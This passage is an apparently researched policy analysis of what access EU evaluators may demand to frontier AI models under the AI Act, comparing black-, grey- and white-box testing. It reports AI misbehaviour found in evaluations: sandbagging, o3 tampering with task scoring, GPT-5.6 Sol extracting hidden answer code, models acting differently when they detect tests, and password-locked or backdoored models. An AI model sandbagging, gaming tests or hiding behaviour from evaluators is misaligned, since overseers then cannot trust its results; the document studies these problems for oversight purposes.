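| Logging | Commission may require the provider to "disable and remove" it | Commission may require the provider to "disable" it |
| Provider's duty | Give access in a "timely and effective" manner | Give access without undue delay to all "necessary" elements |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |

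Article 3(4), which applies strict necessity to experts, also seems to address a complaint from CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, that the draft disregarded Article 78(2). CCIA Europe had also asked for a firm duty on experts to delete data when their contracts end. Article 78(2) requires deletion once the data are no longer needed, rather than at the end of a contract. Providers also gained the right to raise reasoned concerns about an expert's suitability, and the Commission may now invite them to propose other ways of sharing real-time information.

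The deletion of "and remove" probably matters for security. If a provider had been ordered to remove its logging measures, rather than only disable them during a test, it might have had to rebuild part of its security system afterwards.

### Should model access be a last resort?

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to rely on documents where possible, then on an API, and to seek deeper access only if these were not enough. It cited Article 78(2), which it summarized as limiting the AI Office to data strictly necessary for exercising its powers. That summary omits the words about the risk from AI systems, which raise doubt about whether the provision covers models.

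The argument works for compliance checks, where the Commission must already have found the information from Article 91 insufficient. It doesn't work as a general rule for investigations of systemic risk, because Article 92 sets no such condition for them. Legislators could have included one, as they did for national authorities. Söderlund explains that these authorities may see the source code of a high-risk AI system, such as certain recruitment or policing software, only if testing and auditing based on the provider's information have proved insufficient.

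Strict necessity may still lead to much the same result in many cases. If the Commission can answer its question from a provider's test records, it does not need to access the model. But strict necessity does not require the Commission to try every less intrusive method first. For example, ordinary prompts through an API won't show whether someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards, so requiring the Commission to run them first would only delay the investigation.

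BSA (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed requiring a dialogue with the provider before any request for access, to determine what access was necessary and proportionate. Under the Act, the AI Office "may" start such a dialogue, and the Commission left it optional. A dialogue could show that a narrower request would be enough, but a provider that wanted to hide something could also use it to delay access.

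### Do evaluators need the weights?

BSA argued that access to weights exceeds what a regulatory assessment requires. It pointed out that regulators otherwise expect developers to guard their weights closely, and cited a RAND report that listed 38 ways to attack them. It feared that once the EU demanded weights, governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law would do the same. It thought the AI Office could achieve all its objectives through controlled API access, joint testing, or secure environments that leave the weights in the developer's custody. It also noted that the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models does not require companies to give evaluators the weights.

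These are strong objections to sending the Commission a copy. But the European Commission's text refers to "access to model weights", which can be given without a copy. An expert could study the weights on the provider's own servers, in an environment much like the ones BSA recommends. If BSA would accept that, the disagreement is largely about who holds the weights. If BSA means that experts should only be able to send prompts, it needs to show that prompts are enough, and its submission contains no evidence that they are.

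Assessing a model can include fine-tuning it to undo its refusals, yet BSA also presented the ability to fine-tune as a sign that weight access goes too far. Its objection to source code access is weaker still. BSA said this access would add no value and asked the Commission to delete it from the draft implementing regulation. But Article 92(3) of the Act names source code, so the deletion would not have removed the power to access it.

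Uuk (2026) argues the opposite in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, submitted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Uuk says that tests through an API miss some systemic risks and that access to weights and infrastructure is particularly important for finding them. The main evidence is METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR reported that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results and that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging" (when a model deliberately underperforms on a test).

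The example shows a weakness in testing from outside, but not that METR needed the weights. Uuk says METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning, and a company can share written reasoning and background information without sharing the weights. Uuk also cites research showing that outside evaluators usually cannot examine activations, gradients or weights, but this does not establish how much more they would find if they could.

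### Versions without safeguards

Uuk also asked the Commission to clarify that it could test a model with and without its safeguards, because tests of the released version alone might miss dangerous capabilities. The July text does not mention versions without safeguards, but the Commission may be able to get them anyway. If a company's staff use a helpful-only model, employee-level access seems to cover it. A safety classifier that blocked the Commission's test prompts could also count as a technical constraint that materially impedes the evaluation.

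The rules are less clear if the provider has no helpful-only version. Article 92(3) gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and Article 2 of the implementing regulation does not expressly require a provider to train another one. The Commission's experts might then need the weights to remove the refusals themselves. So a provider that declined to make a helpful-only version could strengthen the Commission's case for access to the weights, which companies are usually much more anxious to protect.

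### Employee-level access and the hosting infrastructure

According to PPC Land, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected on the day the draft appeared that employee-level access would set "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". It proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. The objection is a good one, because engineers building a model need different access from evaluators looking for its dangers, and companies differ in how much they let their staff see. The Commission made clear that employee-level access is not a ceiling, so a secretive company cannot limit evaluators by restricting its own staff. But only the general condition that access be appropriate addresses the complaint that some employees may have far broader access than an evaluation requires.

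BSA objected to the word "modify" because it could allow the Commission to change how a live model behaves. The final wording ties any changes to the Commission's interaction with the model, which suggests temporary changes during a test. It does not expressly require a separate copy for the test, although a decision under paragraph 1 could require one.

BSA also asked whose infrastructure the Commission meant. A company that publishes its model's weights may no longer host the model, while thousands of other organizations run copies it doesn't control. BSA wanted to limit the provider's duty to infrastructure it owns or controls, but the July text has no such limit. Access to infrastructure raises a privacy problem for closed models hosted by the provider, because users' conversations may pass through the same servers. Article 2 has no separate rule on personal data, but the Commission would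 have to follow the data minimization rule for EU institutions, regardless of how far Article 78(2) extends.

### Turning off the logs

Uuk supported the power to disable logging because a provider that watched the tests could adapt its model's behaviour to them. For example, if the logs showed hundreds of questions about one family of viruses, the provider could work out what the Commission suspected and train the model to avoid that subject before the evaluation ended.

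Both industry associations objected. CCIA Europe pointed out that the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity, and that logs help them do so. BSA added that without logs a provider could not verify that the Commission had used its access only for the stated purpose. This matters for data minimization because, without a record, nobody could later show that the Commission had kept a promise to look only at, for example, the model's answers on cyberattacks.

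The concerns are compatible because different records serve different purposes. A provider trying to prevent theft needs to know who connected, when, and how much data left its servers, but it does not need to read the Commission's prompts. BSA suggested a logging protocol that the provider and the Commission would agree on, and CCIA Europe suggested controlled evaluation environments. The July text permits such arrangements, since the Commission may order a provider to disable logging only as far as necessary. The text does not require the Commission to keep its own record in place of the provider's.

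### Trade secrets and the burden of proof

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, makes the opposite complaint to the industry groups. He considers "strictly necessary" a disproportionately high threshold that the Act does not define. He argues that regulators must justify their requests, while a company can often delay or block access merely by asserting that something is a trade secret. He wants companies to have to substantiate these claims within 30 days by showing the specific harm that disclosure would cause.

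Part of the criticism rests on Gauci's quotation of Article 78 as providing that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the Article does not contain those words. The closest passage is Article 78(1)(b), which lists the effective implementation of the Act, including inspections, investigations and audits, among the interests that confidentiality should protect. More importantly, Articles 91 and 92 contain no exception for trade secrets. A provider must supply what the Commission lawfully requests and risks a fine if it refuses.

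Söderlund reads the Act more favourably. She borrows the idea of "qualified transparency" from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in which a trusted body sees a company's secrets in full and must keep them confidential. Söderlund argues that the Trade Secrets Directive leaves room for disclosure laws, and that the AI Act is one of them. A company must disclose the information an authority needs to assess compliance, whatever legal protection it claims for that information. But she doubts that disclosure will be enough, because officials must also understand what they receive, and she cites a warning that the AI Office has a limited budget for a very long list of duties.

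On secrecy, Söderlund's reading fits Articles 91 and 92 better. Trade secrecy affects how the Commission must handle the weights, but it does not entitle a provider to withhold them. Gauci's criticism is stronger on necessity, because a provider can accept this and still dispute whether the Commission needs the weights. But the CJEU's ruling on the Latvian car adverts makes "strictly necessary" more specific than he suggests, and it confirms that the authority bears the burden of proof.

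That ruling also limits how far legislators could follow Gauci's proposal. They could make a company prove why its source code should stay out of an evaluation, since the code is the company's own secret. The same requirement would be harder to justify for users' conversations, because the users would have no say in how hard the company argued against letting the Commission read them.

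## Black-box, grey-box and white-box evidence

Under a strict necessity test, the European Commission can demand a model's weights only if it could not answer its question with less. Companies have long argued that testing from outside is enough. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, called that claim unsubstantiated and argued against it.

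Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of satisfactory answers can guarantee that a model will never fail. Test results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of trying, and a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. They conclude that audits need access to the model's internals and to information about how the developer made it, and that auditors should always disclose how much access they had.

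### What each level of access involves

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and sees its outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. The auditor can then run standard question sets, try to talk the model out of a refusal, or use another program to search for prompts that do so. The developer reveals how the model behaves but not how it produces that behaviour. Even so, a rival can train its own model on the outputs, a practice called distillation. Hurel and colleagues class distillation as a form of model theft that requires only queries, and mention OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done it.

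With grey-box access, the auditor also gets limited access to the model's internals or controls, such as token probabilities, some activations or restricted fine-tuning. Token probabilities make it easier to search for weaknesses, because they show whether a change to the prompt has brought the model closer to a harmful answer even if it still refuses. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that token probabilities can also reveal part of the model's design.

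The last step in the small language models used by Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turns 512 internal numbers into scores for 48,262 possible tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same 512 patterns. Someone who collects more than 512 complete lists can count the patterns, and so learn the width of the network from its outputs alone.

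With white-box access, the auditor can study and change all of the model's internals, including activations and gradients. To find which of 1,000 small changes to a prompt would weaken a refusal most, an auditor without gradients may have to try them one by one, whereas a single gradient calculation gives a rough estimate for all of them. The auditor can also alter activations directly, which may expose a failure that hardly any prompt would trigger.

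White-box access can also produce evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a hypothetical auditor testing whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals, but white-box access also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information about users' politics that it would need to pander. This evidence is not conclusive, because the activations may encode the information in a form the classifier cannot detect, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are still imperfect.

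The worst leak from white-box access is a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues report that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and that the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

### Cases that strain the labels

Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box access" to mean an interface that lets an auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its parameters. They also point out that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop someone reconstructing a model. Security depends on what the interface returns. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to help a thief much, but other numbers might. For example, an auditor who knows that an activation is 2 and that its product with a certain weight is 0.6 can calculate that the weight is 0.3.

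Charnock and colleagues count raw chain of thought and helpful-only models as black-box access, because the auditor still only sends and reads text. Both can reveal a great deal. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to assist a real cyberattack. Raw chain of thought shows how a model works through a problem, which would also help a rival trying to imitate the model.

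Experts disagree about which level some kinds of access belong to. Hurel and colleagues adopt Charnock and colleagues' three overall levels but move raw chain of thought from the lowest level to the middle one. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, treat it as grey-box if the auditor supplies only the training examples, and as white-box if the auditor also chooses the loss function, the formula whose value training is meant to minimize.

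*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper about investigating AI systems after an incident, departs further from this usage. Its grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts and records of a deployed system but none of the model's internals. A request for "grey-box access" could therefore mean either the token probabilities for an auditor's own test prompts, which need not concern any real person, or a store of users' conversations. To comply with data minimization, an auditor would have to request specific items rather than "grey-box access".

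### Depth of access and amount of information

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three factors that determine how much an evaluator can learn: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, which they link to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, versions from different stages of training, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, safety classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, classifier responses | All activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, full access to classifiers |
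| Development information | Dual-use topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safety filters | Tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed testing methods | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, collections of hostile prompts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

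They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. In January 2026 they considered AL3 experimental because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

Evaluators given three weeks or less to test a model usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, and tend to find only obvious problems. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sometimes evaluators get no access before release. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Evaluators without early access have to test the public product, with its safety filters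 on and a cap on queries.

The levels are convenient shorthand, but they are poorly suited to defining a legal request. An auditor who needs gradients may not need the detailed contents of the training data, yet AL3 includes both. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company can choose a different level for each kind of access. The names can also mislead. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "minimal information", but it includes the design of the safety filters, which their list of disclosures classes as substantial. They also count some activations as grey-box access, but AL2 does not include any.

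Depth of access is how far into the model an auditor's tools can reach, and it does not determine how much information the auditor receives. An auditor could run a white-box analysis on the developer's servers and take away a single number. Another auditor with only black-box access could take away 100,000 transcripts from a helpful-only model, which is far more information that could leak.

Deeper access can reduce the amount of data an auditor needs. If a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 30 per cent of the time, an auditor who sees only its choices needs about 2,000 of them to measure that rate to within two percentage points. An auditor who sees the token probabilities can read the rate from one query. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, but they don't think one kind of access can fully replace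 another. For example, a hidden trigger planted in a model may be very hard to find with black-box queries, even if the auditor has the whole training dataset.

### What 10,000 clean answers show

Some researchers think black-box access can be enough. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard it as the minimum for any audit and often the best balance between the auditor's needs, trade secrets, privacy and cost. An auditor's black-box observations are certain to apply to the finished system, whereas a flaw in the training data may not affect it. In a related article, *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare a black-box audit to crash-testing a car, and full access to inspecting every component.

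Their main examples concern questions such as whether a hiring tool discriminates by race or gender. Black-box tests work well for these questions because an auditor can answer them by comparing averages across many applicants. Frontier auditors often look for an event that may happen once in a million uses but do great harm.

The calculation is the same as for the sample of employees' sessions. If a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n independent queries show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p for which that chance is 5 per cent:

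(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 queries without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. That rate would allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may well be zero, but the test cannot establish that. The auditor would need about three billion queries without a failure to lower the bound to one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluators typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send deployed models billions a day.

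The formula also assumes that the queries are independent and that the auditor recognizes every failure. If the 10,000 queries are 100 prompts sent 100 times each, and failure depends mostly on the prompt, the bound is closer to 3 per cent than to 0.03 per cent. If the program that checks the answers misses half the failures, the bound doubles.

Whether a bound of 0.03 per cent is good enough depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis serves as a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the model fails more than 0.03 per cent of the time, 10,000 clean queries are enough to reject that presumption. The same queries would only fail to disprove a presumption that the model is safe, and so would ten clean queries. A developer could therefore pass the second kind of audit by limiting the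 number of queries.

### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/n bound applies only to uses that resemble the tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose developer tested it almost entirely in dry weather. A customer in a snowy region drives in conditions that the tests barely covered.

In Srivastava's model, a hidden trigger makes the system fail. Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million test queries but one in a hundred real uses. An auditor who sends 10,000 queries has only a 1 per cent chance of encountering it, and will most likely report a failure rate below 0.03 per cent. The real rate is 1 per cent, or 10 million failures in a billion uses. Three million queries would give the auditor a 95 per cent chance of finding the trigger. If the test inputs never contain the trigger, no number of queries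 will find it, and the auditor cannot tell which situation applies.

Srivastava also proves that adapting each query to the previous answers does not help an auditor much, but this proof covers only triggers scattered at random among the possible inputs. These are worst cases, and he does not claim that ordinary models contain them. Real triggers often follow a pattern that people can guess. An auditor who guesses that snow may be a trigger can test the car in snow, and ten well-chosen tests there may reveal more than another million in sunshine. Misuse is harder to anticipate, because attackers deliberately look for inputs that testers missed.

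White-box access helps with this problem but does not remove it. Srivastava considers a probe that reads the model's activations and flags inputs containing the trigger. If the probe catches a share s of these inputs, wrongly flags a share f of all others, and flags a share q of real inputs overall, the trigger's true frequency is (q − f)/(s − f). With s at 90 per cent, f at 5 per cent and q at 5.85 per cent, the trigger is present in 1 per cent of real uses. The auditor can estimate this without waiting for the model to fail, but still needs a sample of real inputs or a good imitation of one. In this case, deeper access to the model would not replace data about how people use it.

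The tests can also differ from real use because the model recognizes them as tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators must now assume this evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. It recommends giving evaluators access to raw chain of thought, intermediate activations, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and "steerable" versions in which they can suppress the internal signals associated with being tested. Apollo Research would benefit from this access, but the basic problem does not depend on its judgement. If a model behaves well whenever it notices a test, even a million tests that it notices provide no evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

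### Measuring rare outputs with token probabilities

If the test inputs are representative, token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a harmful answer has 20 tokens. The model nearly always begins with a refusal, so the first token of the harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but each of the other 19 then has a probability of 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1 in 74,000. An auditor who could only sample answers would need about 220,000 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this one at least once. With token probabilities, the auditor can calculate its probability in a single pass through the model.

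An answer that is unlikely on any one query can become likely over many. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the answer, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues used such probabilities to forecast failures. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and calculated how likely several Claude models were to answer each query with a specific piece of harmful information. Most of the risk came from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. The researchers took the ten highest probabilities in a small test set, plotted them on a scale where extreme values tend to fall along a straight line, and extended the line to predict the highest probability in a larger set. Their forecasts of the risk from 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value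 in 86 per cent of the misuse cases.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, though far better than a count of zero failures. The quick calculation also covers only one exact wording, and a model could give the same dangerous advice in many other ways. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues also sampled whole answers and checked them for key words, which took much more computation. They assumed throughout that the test queries came from the same source as the real ones. They suggest building test sets from past usage, which would make the forecasts more reliable but could require users' conversations.

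Wu and Hilton studied a related problem, in which the output is rare because few inputs produce it. They estimated probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using about 65,000 model runs per method, and compared the estimates with the results of 4.3 billion random samples. Their most successful approach was importance sampling, in which the researcher draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the output, then corrects for this by giving them less weight. An input drawn 1,000 times as often as normal counts for a thousandth as much.

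Wu and Hilton used gradients to find those inputs, so an auditor would need white-box access to do the same. They studied only single tokens in models with at most four layers, a much simpler problem than predicting whether a frontier model will sabotage a project. Researchers are still developing the technique. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities.

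### What development information adds

An auditor can have development information, such as training data and internal test results, regardless of how much access they have to the model, even if they have none. Casper and colleagues therefore call access to this information "outside-the-box".

Information about how a developer trained and tested a model often determines what a test result means. If the developer trained the model on the auditor's test questions, 10,000 clean answers may show only that the model memorized the questions. If an auditor knows which languages and subjects the developer's own tests covered, it can spend its limited time on the gaps. These facts may fit on a page, and can be more useful than many extra queries.

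An auditor with black-box access can use the system prompt to tell whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because it was following an instruction. Even a short disclosure may help, as when OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. But an auditor who receives only such a confirmation has to trust that it is accurate.

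An auditor with grey-box access can save a lot of work by using the developer's fine-tuning code and settings, since developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that work well. An auditor who fine-tunes a model badly may wrongly conclude that it lacks a capability. With white-box access, an auditor who has the versions from before and after a safety fix, and knows what the developer trained the model on in between, can check whether the fix removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

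Information about how a model was developed cannot replace tests of the finished model. Cen and colleagues explain that the same training data can produce a hiring tool that discriminates or one that does not, depending on how the developer uses the data. But development information can show whether the developer took reasonable care, which no number of queries to the model can show.

Information about how a model was trained can be among a company's most valuable secrets. Cen and colleagues consider the training procedure more likely to expose trade secrets than the training data, the untrained model or the finished model. Hurel and colleagues warn of "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model without stealing any weights. An evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally pass on such knowledge. Casper and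 colleagues argue, however, that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to hire researchers from their competitors.

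## What each level of access shows about dangerous capabilities

In a capability test, an auditor gives a model a dangerous task, or a safer one that requires similar skills, and measures how well it does. The auditor usually wants an upper bound on what the model could do, but the score is only a lower bound. A model that finds no serious flaws in a program, for example, may have failed for reasons unrelated to its ability. Deeper access is useful mainly for ruling out those reasons.

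### Four causes of a low score

A model may score badly because it lacks the ability or because it refuses to help. The auditor may also have elicited the ability poorly, for instance with unclear instructions or broken tools. Or the model may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

These causes can produce identical scores. Suppose a model can complete 80 of 100 tasks, but it refuses 20 of those 80 and faults in the auditor's software spoil another 15. It scores 45, the same as a weaker model that can complete only 45 tasks but never refuses and encounters no faults.

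Refusals are the easiest cause to identify, though a vague or incomplete answer can look like ignorance. The auditor can repeat the tasks with a helpful-only version of the model. In the example, the score would rise to 60, and the auditor would know that refusals had hidden 15 successes.

To find elicitation problems, auditors read transcripts of failed attempts and check whether the model made a real mistake or failed because a tool was broken. This takes time but requires no access to the model's internals. Auditors can also compare their results with the developer's. If the model scored 75 in the developer's tests and 60 in the auditor's on the same tasks, something is probably wrong with the auditor's setup.

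Sandbagging is harder to detect because deliberate errors can look like genuine mistakes. The model's raw chain of thought may reveal a decision to underperform, and fine-tuning the model on correct answers may bring out the missing ability. OpenAI's system card for o3, a model it released in April 2025, reports that when Apollo Research gave the model a goal and strongly nudged it to pursue that goal, it sometimes sandbagged evaluations if doing so helped it achieve the goal.

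No test directly shows that a model lacks an ability. The auditor can only infer this after making the other three explanations unlikely.

### Testing a model by altering it

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much a tester misses by changing only a model's input. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published, and trained versions of it to forget biology that could help someone make a weapon, a process called unlearning. They saved eight versions from each of eight unlearning methods and added one that another group had released, for a total of 65 models.

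They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five changed only the input, and six altered the model's activations or weights. They measured success with multiple-choice biology questions, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent.

The original model scored 70 per cent. After unlearning, the best version from each of the eight methods scored between 24 and 32 per cent, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Input-only tests raised these scores to 39 per cent at most. Altering the models raised seven of the eight to between 57 and 71 per cent. The eighth reached only 36 per cent, but unlearning had badly damaged its ability to write fluently.

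Fine-tuning was the most effective alteration. The better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best input-only test on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AISI also contributed a private input-only test, which the researchers who developed the unlearned models could not see in advance, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

The results suggest that the biology knowledge had remained in the models' weights and that fine-tuning did not teach it again, even though some of the training text consisted of biology papers. The researchers used very little training, and the scores returned to roughly the original 70 per cent without going much beyond it. Giving the same training to a model that had never learned the biology would test this more directly.

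How much these results matter depends on what an attacker can do. An attacker who downloads or steals a model's weights can fine-tune them, so testing an altered model measures that risk directly. When users can only send prompts to a closed model, the altered model's score is a cautious estimate of what they might achieve with prompts nobody has discovered yet.

Che and colleagues also examined whether the alterations helped predict how a model would fare against the most successful input-only test. Predictions based on other input-only tests had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results. Adding results from altered models raised the correlation to 0.83. The predictions then explained about 69 per cent of the variation between models, up from 59 per cent, a modest gain for an auditor concerned only with prompts.

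The 64 out of 65 result is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the models descend from one small model, and eight versions saved during the same training run are not independent. When Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to do better than changing the input, but nine were too few to show whether one result reliably predicts the other. The percentages may be quite different for a frontier model.

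*TamperBench* (2026) provides a standard set of tests for altered models. It measures general ability as well as harmfulness, which matters because a clumsy alteration can damage a model and make it look safer than it is.

If a regulator may request only what is strictly necessary, these experiments support a request to fine-tune the model more than a request for a copy of its weights. The developer can run the fine-tuning on its own servers with examples the auditor supplies. The developer would have to accept dangerous examples, though, because filtering them out would prevent the test.

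### Recovering a hidden ability

Unlearning is meant to remove an ability, whereas a sandbagging model still has the ability and conceals it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) imitated sandbagging by training models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They built an ordinary version of these models and another designed to resist elicitation. The researchers used the password to see what a model could do, then tried to get the same performance without it.

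On multiple-choice questions, the researchers recovered the hidden ability of both versions with careful prompting but not by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the resistant version. Combining methods also helped. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

Results did not consistently improve from black-box to white-box access. Steering requires access to activations, but it did worse than prompting, which requires no special access. Fine-tuning on an auditor's own examples, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access, did best. An auditor who asked for activations but not fine-tuning could therefore receive more sensitive access and learn less than one who asked for fine-tuning.

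The researchers knew that each model had a hidden ability, and they had correct answers to train it with. A frontier auditor may lack both advantages. For the hardest tasks, such as finding a new kind of software flaw, an auditor may have no correct solutions. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might also be harder to unlock than one trained to respond to a password.

### What METR could not conclude about o3

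METR's evaluation of o3, published on 16 April 2025, is an early example of an evaluator explaining what it could not establish with the access it had. According to the system card, METR spent 15 days testing earlier versions of o3 and a smaller model, and OpenAI shared some internal results to help METR interpret its findings.

METR estimated that o3 has a time horizon of about an hour and a half, meaning that it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. In roughly 1 per cent of attempts, o3 tried to get a good score without doing the task properly. In one task, making a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts.

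METR saw nothing in o3's outputs that suggested sandbagging, but said outputs would not necessarily reveal it. It thought reliable detection would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. Uuk later cited this weakness of output-based testing when arguing for access to model weights.

Testing was also limited by time and software, which had little to do with access to the model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test …* (2025) quotes METR as saying that it had worked quickly and used only "simple agent scaffolds" (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). METR expected that more effort at elicitation would produce higher scores, but this required more days and better software.

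METR still concluded that its results did not indicate a significant catastrophic risk from o3.

### What evaluators received afterwards

METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and could also examine the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of this reasoning helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said better access and better testing methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than before. The model's written reasoning and OpenAI's answers provided much of what was missing from the o3 evaluation, and neither required access to the weights.

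In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because no changes to its architecture or training incentives had seriously affected the risk. An evaluator can hardly learn about such changes from a model's answers. A little information about the model's development allowed METR to rely on much of its earlier work.

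METR received more access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final version and a "railfree" version, which, judging by the name, lacked some of the usual safeguards. It also provided the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its Codex software for outside assessors, and updated answers to METR's questions about risk. METR (2026) still did not consider any of its estimates of the model's time horizon robust.

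The difficulty was cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
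|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure can make a capable model look weak, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

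METR received much of what it had lacked in the o3 evaluation, but the result was less certain. Access to the weights would probably not have solved this, since METR mainly needed longer tasks that were harder to cheat on. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

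METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 22 September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the most recent in the series.

### Where outside testing is enough

An auditor rarely needs to see a model's internals when the model succeeds at a dangerous task, because the success itself shows the capability. For example, OpenAI's system card reports that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges and 7 of 13 medium ones when the cybersecurity company Pattern Labs tested it on simulated attacks.

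o3 solved none of the four hard challenges, but failing them is much weaker evidence about its abilities than solving them would have been. If the four were a random sample of similar challenges, a model able to solve half of all such challenges would still have a 1 in 16 chance of failing all four. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. That conclusion depends partly on o3's failures, and therefore on how well Pattern Labs elicited its abilities.

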